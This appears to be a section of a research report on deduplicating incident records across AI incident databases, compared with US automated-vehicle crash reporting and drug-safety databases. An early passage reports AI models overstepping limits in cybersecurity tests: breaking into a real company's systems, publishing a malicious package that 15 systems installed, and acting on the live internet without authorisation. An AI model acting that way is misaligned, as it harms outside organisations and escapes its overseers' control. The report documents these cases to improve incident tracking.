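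Sources sometimes lack the detail needed to separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues note that investigations of vehicle crashes may group accidents so that they can't be told apart. One entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. If a merged database also has entries for individual Tesla crashes, an analyst may not know which of them the investigation includes.

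### One document, four break-ins

One report can also contain several incidents, as European filings may. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

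- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

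The number four depends on how Anthropic chose to count incidents. Counting runs would give seven, because the Opus 4.7 case consisted of four separate runs of one test, all against the same company. Counting causes might give one, since one outside partner, Irregular, built all the tests and each had the same kind of fault. Counting affected systems would give at least 15 for the Mythos 5 case alone.

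Anthropic's count also rose from three incidents to four. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found the fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. An analyst who treated the July and September documents as duplicates and kept the earlier one would lose an incident, while adding the two counts together would give seven incidents instead of four.

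Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins also changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If a database had a field for cause, the entry for these break-ins would depend on which of Anthropic's two documents was used.

A similar incident makes matching even harder. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. This incident involves the same developer, model and general type of event as the package case. But the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and the September assessment excludes the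 incident. A record that mentions only "unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during testing" could refer to either incident.

The OECD's monitor grouped the three July cases into one record, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*. On 1 September it created a second record for the same three cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the research model's break-in, so one-to-one matching would fail here too.

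A better approach is to keep documents and incidents in separate lists and link each document to every incident it describes. Atherton and McGregor already allow one report to support more than one incident. Recording incidents at the smallest level that the sources support also makes sense, because an analyst can later combine four break-ins into one group but can't recover four from a record that mentions only "several unauthorised intrusions".

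### How much the databases overlap

No published study appears to have measured how many incidents the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC have in common. The three databases don't use shared incident numbers. In 2022, the AI Incident Database's founders planned an identifier for use across databases, but McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the hoped-for network of organisations sharing incident data has not formed.

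To measure how much the databases overlap, researchers would first have to fix a definition of one incident and a period to study. They could then draw a random sample from each database and have two people independently search the other databases for each sampled incident. If the searchers found 120 of 200 incidents sampled from the AI Incident Database in the OECD's monitor, the estimated overlap would be 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Searching by hand is slow, but if researchers relied on a matching program instead, they would count any match it missed as an incident that only one database had.

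The researchers would need to sample from each database and look for matches in the other, because the databases differ so much in size. Even if every incident in the AI Incident Database appeared once in the OECD's monitor, only about a tenth of the OECD's records would have a match. The researchers would also have to report overlap in both incidents and records because of duplicates, since the eleven OECD records that include the Hugging Face break-in all match the same numbered incident.

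A general sample would also provide little information about frontier models. Of the 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, Atherton put 11 in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. At that rate, a sample of 200 would include about 15 incidents from the first group, too few for a useful estimate. Checking every incident in that group would be better.

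### From news stories to regulatory filings

Nobody seems to have tested these grouping methods on confidential filings, and news coverage is a poor substitute. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. Anthropic's break-ins could easily have been among them, because the two affected organisations the company had reached by its July report hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic had told only those organisations and a regulator, there might have been no news story for either database to collect.

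McGregor points out that a detailed written account of harm may help someone who later sues the company, so fear of lawsuits may make filings even vaguer.

The existing methods depend on details that a filing may lack. Editors search for names, places and distinctive phrases, while the OECD's software compares summaries based on up to three articles. California's "short and plain statement" might include neither a victim's name nor a second account. Public reports can also omit details. In the Epoch AI entry, for example, Epoch's report names the testing firm but not the models or their developers, because Epoch hadn't verified which ones were involved. If a developer reported the same events without naming Epoch, the two accounts might have little in common except the month.

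Some filings will concern events that the AI Incident Database would probably leave out even if they became public. Its guide generally excludes model errors that occur in testing and have no consequences outside it, but California's deception category can cover an event that affects nobody outside the company. Editors of news-based databases therefore have little experience with such incidents.

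## Crash reports for automated vehicles: a mandatory system that counted some crashes more than once

Since 2021, road-safety officials in the United States have required companies to report crashes involving their automated systems. Most of the data are public, so people outside the regulators can count the duplicates, which they cannot do for AI filings.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *Standing General Order 2021-01*, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and rideshare companies.

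The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

### Why one crash produced several reports

Under the original rules, a vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its driving system and its operator could all have to report the same crash. After a serious crash, each company had to send NHTSA a report within one day, a follow-up within ten days and further updates when it learned something new. If a robotaxi injured a cyclist and three companies each sent a first report, a follow-up and one later update, NHTSA would receive nine documents about one crash.

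Parts suppliers could add even more reports of the same crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a carmakers' trade group, gave the example of a car whose camera, radar and processors come from three different suppliers. If the car crashed with its Level 2 system on, the carmaker and all three suppliers might each have to report it, for a total of four reports.

The Alliance expected at least two companies to report most crashes, so NHTSA's forecast of 3,400 Level 2 crashes a year would mean at least 6,800 reports. It also objected that a carmaker would have to report crashes of vehicles that another company had refitted with its own driving system, which the carmaker might know little about. The Alliance was arguing for less paperwork, so it had a reason to emphasise duplication.

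Companies had to report allegations before verifying them, so two reports of the same crash could disagree just because one company had better data, such as a live feed from the vehicle.

### How NHTSA links the reports

NHTSA gives each company's report a Report ID. When the company updates the report, the ID stays the same and the version number goes up, so an analyst can keep only the latest version. Reports from different companies have different Report IDs, even if they concern the same crash. To connect them, NHTSA adds a Same Incident ID, which all reports of one crash should share.

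NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data, explains that the agency generates the Same Incident ID from information in the report, but doesn't give the exact formula. The form has fields for the date, time, address and coordinates of the crash and for the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to each vehicle. Two reports with the same VIN and time almost certainly describe the same crash. In 2023 NHTSA added a field for naming other companies that should also report the crash.

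This method depends on companies filling in the form correctly. NHTSA warns on the page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a missing or incorrect VIN can leave the Same Incident ID blank or wrong. The ID can also differ between two versions of the same report.

Outsiders can't easily correct such errors, because the public files omit the last six characters of the VIN and the day of the crash, and NHTSA may also remove the address. Until March 2023, a few companies appeared under several spellings of their names. For part of that year, the versions of a single report were sometimes spread across NHTSA's three data files, so someone who downloaded only one file could have mistaken an outdated version for the latest.

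Researchers have had to remove some of the duplicates themselves. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) looked for records with the same place and time and removed the extra copies. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset that merges NHTSA's reports with Californian records and news stories, relied on manual checking. *AVOID* is probably the closest parallel to a database that merges AI incident filings with news-based records.

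### Why the charts don't add up

By 15 May 2022, 25 companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles equipped with automated driving systems. NHTSA reached this figure by matching reports of the same crash, but it could still include duplicates where the reports lacked enough information to match. The agency's *Summary Report* (2022) warned that the number of reports was higher than the number of crashes and "is not a meaningful safety metric".

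The bars in some of NHTSA's charts add up to more than the number of crashes. If a developer reports a minor injury and the vehicle's operator reports none for the same crash, NHTSA may count the crash under both "minor" and "no injuries" in its chart of injuries, and under both companies in its chart of who reported. Each bar correctly shows how many crashes had at least one report in that category, but adding up the bars counts this crash twice. Some charts would add up to more than the number of crashes even with one report per crash, since a vehicle can be damaged in several places.

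Even a perfect count of crashes wouldn't show which company's vehicles are safer. Companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, and a larger fleet has more chances to crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) calls the reports valuable for monitoring incidents but not enough for comparing risk.

### How many reports were surplus

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted both reports and crashes in NHTSA's files on automated driving systems, from 2021 to August 2026.

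| Stage of cleaning | Number left |
|---|---|
| All filings, including updates | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system confirmed in use, parking lots excluded | 3,031 |
| Separate crashes | 2,668 |

Older versions of reports made up 437 of the original filings, or 12%. After the exclusions, there were an average of 1.14 *records per incident*. Counting reports would therefore have overstated the number of crashes by 14%, even after removing every outdated version. This is far less than the doubling that the Alliance expected, although its forecast was for Level 2 systems, which Jang didn't count.

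Most of the duplication came from two pairs of companies. NHTSA's identifier linked 149 groups of reports from the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and 139 groups from Waymo and the transport operator Transdev. Each group contains at least one surplus report, so these two pairs probably account for about four-fifths of the 363 surplus reports. The average of 1.14 reports per crash is therefore a poor estimate for any one company. The rate could be close to 1 for a company that builds and operates its own vehicles, and close to 2 for one whose partner reports the same crashes.

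The identifier seems to have worked well. Jang found only five pairs of reports that it had failed to link, and confirmed them from narratives that cited each other's Report IDs. NHTSA had therefore caught 358 of the 363 known surplus reports. It may also have missed links between reports that don't cite each other, and the 358 figure doesn't account for false merges, where two different crashes share an identifier.

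In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) also kept the latest version of each report and then grouped reports by Same Incident ID, which left 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. This total isn't directly comparable with Jang's because the periods differ.

Deciding which events to count can matter much more than removing duplicates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared automated vehicles with human drivers (IIHS, 2026). It excluded 25% of the unique records it investigated because the event wasn't on a public road, a human was driving or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest as less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one in six unique records.

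### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 comments

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) ended most repeat filing on 16 June 2025. When several companies are responsible for a vehicle, only one needs to report the crash, unless another has materially different information. A company that learned of the crash only from another's report, and has nothing to add, doesn't have to file. For serious crashes, the amendment also replaced the one-day and ten-day reports with a single report due within five days. Companies send updates only if they learn something new about certain facts, such as how severe the injuries were.

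NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) says that duplicate reports provided "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that they concerned a crash the agency already knew about. The agency estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Single filing explains only part of this reduction, because the amendment also shortened the form and dropped some routine reports. NHTSA expects only 445 of the 9,574 reports it receives each year to be updates.

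However, the duplicates that remain may be harder to match, because a second company now reports mainly when its information differs from the first company's. NHTSA encourages the second company to cite the first report's ID in its narrative but doesn't require it. A required field for that ID would be more reliable, particularly when the VIN is missing.

How much duplication the amendment has prevented is hard to tell, because it also narrowed the reporting criteria. For example, it exempted many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was under $1,000. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from less duplication or from the narrower criteria. Jang's totals combine the periods before and after the amendment, so they don't show how much duplication it prevented.

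In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork requirements, to approve the scheme for another three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) summarises the 14 public comments. Most supported the extension, and the summary mentions no objection to single filing. NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and plans to turn it into a regulation.

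Some comments criticised the data. IIHS complained of "many duplicative records (often containing different information)" and asked for one up-to-date record per crash. Failing that, it wanted NHTSA to mark the primary record and ensure that identifiers were never missing and stayed the same across data releases. NHTSA replied to such requests that research isn't the order's main purpose, but it would consider better ways to present the data.

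Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* focused more on redacted narratives and crashes that companies don't hear about. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later. If only one company reports each crash, such gaps could be harder to notice, because a second company's report can reveal that the first company missed a crash. NHTSA has partly guarded against this by making each company responsible for either reporting a crash or ensuring that another company has.

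### What carries over to AI incidents

Frontier AI can involve a similar chain of companies, where one develops a model, another builds an agent with it and a third runs the agent. If they all report an incident to the same office, that office could, like NHTSA, give each report a permanent number, keep the latest version and add a second number that identifies the incident. It could also ask each company who else is likely to report.

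The crash data also give reason for caution about relying on written descriptions. Jang found that at least 7.5% of the narratives for crashes with injuries did not mention an injury, even though the company had recorded one elsewhere on the form. At least 18% of the narratives for crashes with airbag deployments did not mention the airbags. The "short and plain statement" that California requires from AI developers may well have similar omissions, and the state's statutory list has few other fields that could supply the missing information.

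NHTSA receives all federal reports through one portal, but its single-filing rule doesn't cover state records of the same crashes. California collects its own reports, and 90 of the first 130 crashes happened there. NHTSA acknowledges the overlap but declined to change its requirements to avoid it, preferring to encourage states to align theirs. It also maintains that federal law prevents it from sharing companies' confidential information with state governments. AI incident reports filed in Brussels, Sacramento and New York will overlap in the same way, and no agency has authority over all three to assign a common incident number.

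The biggest difference is that AI incidents have no equivalent of a VIN. A model's name is a poor substitute, because many copies of a model can run at once. If one model is involved in 20 unrelated incidents on random dates within a year, about four of the 190 possible pairs would be expected to fall within three days of each other. Matching on the model's name and an approximate date would wrongly merge those pairs, whereas one car would very rarely have two separate crashes in the same hour.

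The time and place of an AI incident are also often less clear than those of a crash, because an AI agent can act for weeks on computers in several countries. In the water-plant example, the developer moved the start of the incident back by two days after investigating. But the injury at the plant has a definite time and place, and two filings that included both would be nearly as easy to match as two crash reports. For an incident that happens entirely on computers, the best equivalent of a VIN might be the developer's log number for the run in which the model misbehaved. The developer would have to include that number in every filing, or a list of numbers if the incident involved many runs.

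## What audits of drug-safety databases found

Drug-safety reports have no equivalent of a VIN either. Regulators often remove patients' initials and other identifying details before sharing reports, so anyone looking for duplicates has to compare age, sex, drugs, dates and symptoms. In this respect, drug reports are more like AI filings than crash reports are. Estimates of the share of duplicates range from under 1% of one country's reports to 94% of the reports in one safety review, and much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers counted.

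### Rates in the WHO's database

Kiguba and colleagues searched for literature on duplicates in drug-safety databases up to September 2023. From 22,745 titles they kept 58 sources, of which 32 discussed the causes of duplication and only five measured how common it was. As is usual for a review that maps a field, they didn't rate the quality of these sources, so any flaws in the studies could carry over into the review's figures.

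In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014) ran the WHO's matching software on reports in VigiBase, the WHO's database, and estimated that 2.5% of reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates. The software could assess only 1.9 million of the 3.7 million reports. The rest had so little detail that even two identical copies wouldn't have counted as a match. Kiguba and colleagues later applied the 2.5% to the whole database of more than 30 million reports and arrived at about 750,000 duplicates, but nobody knows whether the reports with too little detail to assess have the same rate.

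Only 33% of American drug reports had enough detail for the software to check for duplicates, compared with 92% of Japanese ones. AI filings could easily have the same problem. A filing with only California's four required items might well be impossible to check, so finding few duplicates among such filings would be weak evidence that few exist.

The 2.5% also consists of suspected duplicates. Officials in three countries checked some of the software's results and judged 86% of the British ones, 64% of the Danish ones and 33% of the Spanish ones to be confirmed or likely duplicates. Most of the others were related reports, such as reports on two patients in the same study. The AI equivalent would be reports of two break-ins by the same model during the same round of testing.

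Suspected duplicates made up 15% of the checkable reports from Austria and the Czech Republic, 9.2% of Korea's, 1.4% of the UK's and 0.7% of Spain's. Tregunno and colleagues think Spain's rate was low because regional and national officials had already removed many duplicates before the reports reached the WHO. Earlier cleaning can therefore produce a low rate even if people often reported the same case twice.

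The causes of duplication also varied by country. Independent reports of the same case, such as one from a patient and one from a doctor, accounted for 63% of confirmed duplicates in Denmark, 38% in Spain and 26% in the UK. Follow-ups not linked to the original report accounted for 32% in Spain and 16% in the UK. Reports of the same case from several companies accounted for 6% to 15%.

A technical fault caused 35% of the duplicates among UK reports, more than any other cause. A database update changed the reference numbers of some cases, so the WHO's database recorded new versions of old cases as new cases. Some of them had never been duplicates in the UK's own database. An AI regulator that renumbered its files could similarly create duplicates in every merged database that had already copied them.

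More recent data suggest a similar overall rate. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of the WHO's software on random pairs from 26.9 million drug reports, and a doctor checked the pairs that each version flagged. They estimated that the software detects 0.05 to 0.07 true duplicates per report. If every duplicated case had exactly two records, 2.5 to 3.5 of every 100 reports would be surplus. The true number must be higher, since the software misses some duplicates.

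### What FDA staff found by reading the reports

Janiczak and colleagues looked for duplicates by having people read the reports instead of relying on software. They took 2,297 reports from 12 safety reviews that the FDA completed in 2020, each about one drug or drug class and one kind of harm. Two reviewers assessed each report, including the written narrative, which the public can't see, and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers classified 901 reports, or 39%, as duplicates and sorted them into 237 sets. Half of the sets had two reports, and the largest had 21.

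The 39% comes from a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers chose reports that suited their study instead of drawing them at random, so it is not an estimate for the whole FDA database. The FDA starts a safety review after seeing signs of a problem, and Janiczak and colleagues expect such reviews to contain more duplicates than the rest of the database.

The duplicate rate also varied widely between reviews, from none of the 101 reports in a urology review to 51 of the 54 in a review of anti-infective drugs. Two reviews, one on pain drugs and one in neurology, accounted for 491 of the 901 duplicates. Without those two, the overall rate falls from 39% to 26%, so a different choice of 12 reviews could have given a very different rate.

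The number of companies selling a drug explains at most part of the duplication in these reviews. Each company may report the same case, and the three reviews with the highest duplicate rates covered at least 33 products each. But 31% of reports were duplicates in a rheumatology review of a single product, compared with 15% in a diabetes review of 13 products. This is a reason not to assume that an AI incident involving one developer will have only one record.

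Reports of the same case often differed. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven pieces of information within each set of duplicate reports and counted a set as consistent only if the information was the same in every report.

| Information | Sets that agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Sex | 94% |
| Age | 89% |
| Suspected drugs | 70% |
| Other drugs taken | 62% |
| Outcome | 60% |
| Symptoms, as coded terms | 29% |
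| All seven | 16% |

A program that required all seven fields to match would have found only 39 of the 237 sets in full. It might have found parts of others, because one differing report in a set of five is enough to make the set disagree. Symptoms matched least often. Staff at companies or the FDA translate them into terms from a standard medical dictionary, and two people can choose different terms for the same account. Country and sex matched most often, but many unrelated reports also match on those fields.

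Some of the disagreement came from blank fields. In 120 reports, the age or sex was missing from its field but present in the narrative. Filling in these fields raised the share of sets that agreed on age by 14 percentage points and on sex by 12, but increased the number of sets that agreed on everything only from 36 to 39.

AI filings will probably show the same pattern. Two filings about the same incident should nearly always name the same developer, but many unrelated filings will too. Two filings about the same incident may well list different event types, since the European and Californian categories differ.

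### Why similar wording is weaker evidence within one topic

The narratives were more consistent than the coded fields. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to turn each narrative into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of lists were, with 1 as the highest score. The median score was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. With a cut-off of 0.72, the method caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

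That was an easy test, because two reports picked at random from 12 reviews usually concern different drugs and different kinds of harm. When the researchers compared only reports from the same review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. As mentioned earlier, this comparison produced 30% false alarms even at a stricter cut-off of 0.76, so the original cut-off would have produced at least as many.

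Suppose ten of the 780 possible pairs in a pool of forty AI records are true duplicates. A method with a 6% false-alarm rate would flag about 46 unrelated pairs, and one with a 30% rate would flag 231. Either would also flag nine or ten of the true pairs. A person could still read through the 240 or so pairs flagged at the higher rate, but a program that merged them all would probably chain almost the entire pool into a single incident.

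Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for frontier AI filings. The 30% figure is probably the better guide, since a pool of break-ins by AI agents is more like a single safety review than a random selection of drug reports. The rate might be even higher for vague filings, which lack the patient-specific medical details that drug narratives usually contain.

### How many authorities receive one case

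Van Stekelenborg and colleagues studied seven drug companies and found an average of 3.0 submissions per case version. This figure measures replication, not the rate of duplicates, and shows how much repetition could result from merging the authorities' databases.

The companies counted "expedited" reports, mostly from 2018 to 2020. These are urgent reports that companies must send individually. They sent the first version of each case to an average of 2.9 authorities. If those authorities linked every later version to the first, merging their databases would produce roughly 2.9 records per incident before any duplicates were matched.

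Case versions varied widely around this average. Among the five companies that supplied the full distribution, 12.4% of case versions went to ten or more authorities, and those versions made up about 40% of all submissions. One company sent none of its versions to that many authorities, while another sent 26%.

The recipients also varied from case to case. One company's three most common combinations of authorities covered 78% of the case versions it sent to exactly three recipients, while another company's covered only 28%. Someone who finds a case in one authority's database therefore can't predict which others will have it. AI developers face fewer regulators, but their filings may vary in the same way because each law has its own definition of a reportable incident.

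Almost all recipients of a case had its first version, but missing versions became more common with each update until about the fifth, then levelled off. By the sixth version, the share of recipients that had missed at least one version ranged from about 10% at one company to more than 50% at another. The study didn't examine what the missing versions contained, so some may have made only trivial corrections.

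Companies also received cases from elsewhere. At three companies, between 13% and 28% of case numbers had originated with health authorities, business partners or other outside organisations. A company can therefore receive a case from one authority and send it to another that already has it.

TransCelerate BioPharma, which drug companies fund, paid for the study, and most of its authors worked for drug companies. These companies have an interest in showing that reporting rules create needless work. But the main result is a count of transmissions, and counting transmissions takes less judgement than deciding whether two reports match. The count may be too low, because it leaves out copies that authorities forward to one another.

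### Why the rates differ so widely

Part of the difference comes from how the percentages are calculated. The 39% in the FDA sample includes the one report in each set that an analyst would keep. Leaving those out gives 664 surplus reports, or 29% of the sample. The sample describes 1,633 separate cases, an average of 1.41 reports per case, so counting reports would overstate the number of cases by 41%. The 41% can be compared with the 14% for crashes of automated vehicles.

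Follow-up reports can also be mistaken for duplicates. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) database EudraVigilance holds over 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is about 1.7 reports per case, but the extra reports include follow-ups that the database already links to their cases, so the ratio doesn't show how many of the 17.9 million cases are duplicates.

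The choice of sample affects the measured duplicate rate even more. Kiguba and colleagues cite one study in which 20% of FDA reports linking quinine to low blood platelets were duplicates (28 of 141), and another in which 8% of WHO reports linking clozapine to inflammation of the heart muscle were duplicates (287 of 3,572). Researchers tend to examine a particular drug and reaction because the reports look unusual, and duplicates can make them look that way.

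The highest duplication rates come from cases that doctors first described in medical journals. Kiguba and colleagues give a range of 66% to 87% for such reports in the FDA's database, but this overstates the original result. *More extreme duplication in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* (Hung, Hauben and colleagues, 2022) gave the range for instances of "extreme duplication", defined as those where most reports were duplicates. Because that definition excludes rates below 50%, the range describes the worst clusters and can't serve as an average for published cases.

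Surplus records can be common in such clusters but rare in the database overall, because published cases are a small part of it. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* (2025) puts them at about 2% to 3% of FDA records. Even if 72% of those were surplus, the median in the extreme clusters, that would be only about two of every 100 records in the database.

The rates also depend on how duplicates were detected. Software working on anonymised fields misses duplicates that someone reading the full narrative would recognise, which partly explains why the WHO rates are low and the FDA rates high. In a second FDA sample, which Barrett and colleagues used as test data, the FDA's software flagged likely duplicates among 10,165 reports from 26 sets of cases, and a reviewer confirmed that 3,323 of the reports (33%) were duplicates. That is close to the 39% found by reading alone,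 but neither sample was random.

None of these rates can be applied to a pool of AI incidents. The systems they were measured in also keep changing. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new system that is replacing seven separate databases. Since mergers can create duplicates, the FDA's future rate may differ from the one its staff measured.

### Serious and published cases have the most copies

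The studies found different duplicate rates, but the same kinds of cases tended to have the most copies. In the WHO data, suspected duplicates made up 5.2% of reports of deaths and 11% of reports from published articles, compared with 2.5% of reports overall. Companies sent cases to more authorities than average when they were serious, had been published or involved reactions missing from the drug's reference information, with means between 3.5 and 6.1 authorities per version. The FDA sample shows the pattern most clearly when the rate is calculated within each group.

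| Reports in the FDA sample | Share that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| Serious outcome | 43% |
| No serious outcome | 11% |
| From published cases | 66% |
| From other sources | 32% |

These groups overlap, and a few reviews with many duplicates may account for some of the difference. Serious cases may also be better documented, which would make their duplicates easier to find. But better documentation can't explain the company data, because counting submissions involves no matching, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any single rate.

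Most authorities demand urgent reports of serious reactions that weren't already known, while fewer want reports of milder ones, so serious cases are more likely to be reported repeatedly. Deaths are also reported by more people. Tregunno and colleagues suggest that a hospital doctor, a hospital pharmacy and a family doctor may all report the same death. Published cases are duplicated because many companies and regulators read the same journals, and each may have to enter the cases it finds. Since 2015 EMA has screened journals for companies, partly to stop several of them from entering cases from the same article.

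Frontier AI incidents may well follow the same pattern, since the reporting thresholds depend on harm. Once the European, Californian, New York and Illinois laws are all in force, an incident in which a developer loses control of a model and someone dies could lead to five filings, two of them in Illinois. A break-in that injures nobody might lead to one filing in Brussels or none.

News stories could lead to duplicate AI incident reports, as journal articles do for drug reports. If a newspaper describes an accident caused by an agent that uses models from three companies, all three might file a report based on the same article. Citing the article in each report would help link them. Hung and colleagues used such citations to link drug reports, but they had to standardise the citations first. Software could split 62% of them into author, title and journal before standardisation and 94% afterwards.

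Reports from the public may be less prone to duplication. In the WHO data, only 0.5% of the checkable reports from patients and other non-professionals were suspected duplicates, although British officials had worried that letting patients report directly would create many. However, only 26% of all reports from this group had enough detail to check. A drug reaction also happens to one patient, whereas an AI agent that shuts down a public service could affect thousands of people who might all report it.

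AI incidents are probably reported to fewer recipients than problems with medicines, at least for now, because few governments require AI incident reports. The main exception is Europe, where a developer that notified the AI Office and the national authorities of a dozen affected countries would be reporting to thirteen bodies.

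## What double counting does to totals, trends and warning signals

The number of records in a merged pool is the product of two quantities:

*records = incidents × records per incident*

The number of records is the number of incidents multiplied by the average number of records per incident. If it rises, there may have been more incidents, or each incident may have left more records, and a reader cannot tell which from the count alone.

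### Totals and growth rates

Suppose ten serious incidents happen every half-year and developers report each one in both the EU and California. The merged database then gains 20 records per half-year. If all ten incidents also qualify for reporting in New York once its law takes effect in January 2027, the database gains 30 records in the next half-year, a 50% rise even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. If incidents instead fell from ten to eight, the database would gain 24 records, so a 20% fall in incidents would look like a 20% rise.

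The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because some incidents won't meet New York's definition. If half of the incidents met it, the pool would gain 25 records. But a 25% rise is easier to mistake for a real change than a 50% one.

Duplication does not distort growth rates if it stays constant. If every incident leaves two records and incidents rise from 10 to 15, records rise from 20 to 30, and growth is 50% on either count. The total and the increase are still twice what they should be. But if records per incident rose from 1.0 to 1.2 while the number of incidents stayed flat, incidents would appear to grow by 20%. A pool with heavy but steady duplication can therefore give a more accurate trend than a pool with light duplication that is getting worse.

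Someone who wants the trend from 2026 to 2027 can avoid matching records by leaving out New York's and counting only those from the EU and California in both years. This misses any incident recorded only in New York, and it fails if one of the other regulators changes its threshold. For a trend, though, it is probably safer than adding a new source and trying to correct for it.

Follow-up reports can also distort a trend if someone files them as new records, because this counts incidents from one period again in the next. Suppose 12 incidents happen in the first half of a year and six in the second. If six of the first 12 each get one follow-up record after 1 July, the pool has 12 records in each half, although the number of incidents has halved. Europe's four-weekly updates make this a realistic risk for any incident that takes months to resolve.

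### Error margins that are too narrow

Even if the underlying risk never changes, some years will have more incidents than others by chance. Analysts usually model counts of independent events with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. An expected count of 100 therefore has a standard deviation of 10, the square root of the variance, and a 95% margin of about 20 either way.

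Duplicate records are not independent, because four records of one incident arrive together or not at all. Suppose half of all incidents leave one record and half leave four, for a mean of 2.5 records per incident. If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the record count is the expected number of incidents times the mean *square* of the records per incident. That mean square is (1 + 16) / 2 = 8.5, so the variance is 8.5 / 2.5 = 3.4 times the mean. The usual error margin, which assumes independent records, is therefore too narrow by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8.

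With 40 expected incidents, this invented pool would hold about 100 records. The usual method would give a range of 80 to 120, but the correct range is 64 to 136. Duplicates make the data look more precise than they are, because the records describe only about 40 separate events.

This matters most when someone asks whether incidents have increased. Suppose the true incident rate is the same in two successive years, and an analyst uses a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate. With this pattern of duplication, the false positive rate would be about 29%. Even if every incident left exactly two records, the error margin for the growth rate would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4, although the growth rate itself would be right on average.

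How much the usual margins of error need widening depends on how unevenly the copies are spread across incidents. In Jang's crash data, 3,031 reports described 2,668 crashes. If no crash had more than two reports, the variance of the report count would be about 1.24 times the mean, and the margins would need to be only 11% wider. In the sample of drug reports that Janiczak and colleagues checked by hand, 1,396 cases had one report each and 237 cases shared 901. If those 237 cases had equal numbers of reports, the variance would be about 2.1 times the mean, and the margins would need to be about 45% wider. The true figures must be higher, because the number of reports per case varied, with a maximum of 21.

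### The apparent share of serious incidents

Serious incidents tend to have more duplicate reports, partly because more authorities want to hear about them, so a merged database can overstate the share of incidents that are serious. In an invented example, 30 incidents happen each year, six of them serious. Developers report the serious ones in the EU and California, and also in New York once its law applies. They report the others only in the EU.

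| | Incidents | Records before New York's law | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Other | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Share that is serious | 20% | 33% | 43% |

The apparent share is already too high before New York's law takes effect, and it then rises by another ten percentage points. A reader might conclude that AI incidents are becoming more dangerous, when the only change is that one more office receives reports of the serious ones.

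The total can also mislead if the mix of incidents changes. Suppose that, with all three laws in force, each serious incident produces three records and each other incident produces one. If serious incidents doubled from six to 12 while the others fell from 24 to 18, there would still be 30 incidents, but the pool would grow from 42 records to 54. Records per incident would rise even though nobody's filing habits had changed. The larger total would correctly reflect that something had got worse, but its 29% growth would match neither the change in all incidents, which was zero, nor the change in serious ones, which was 100%.

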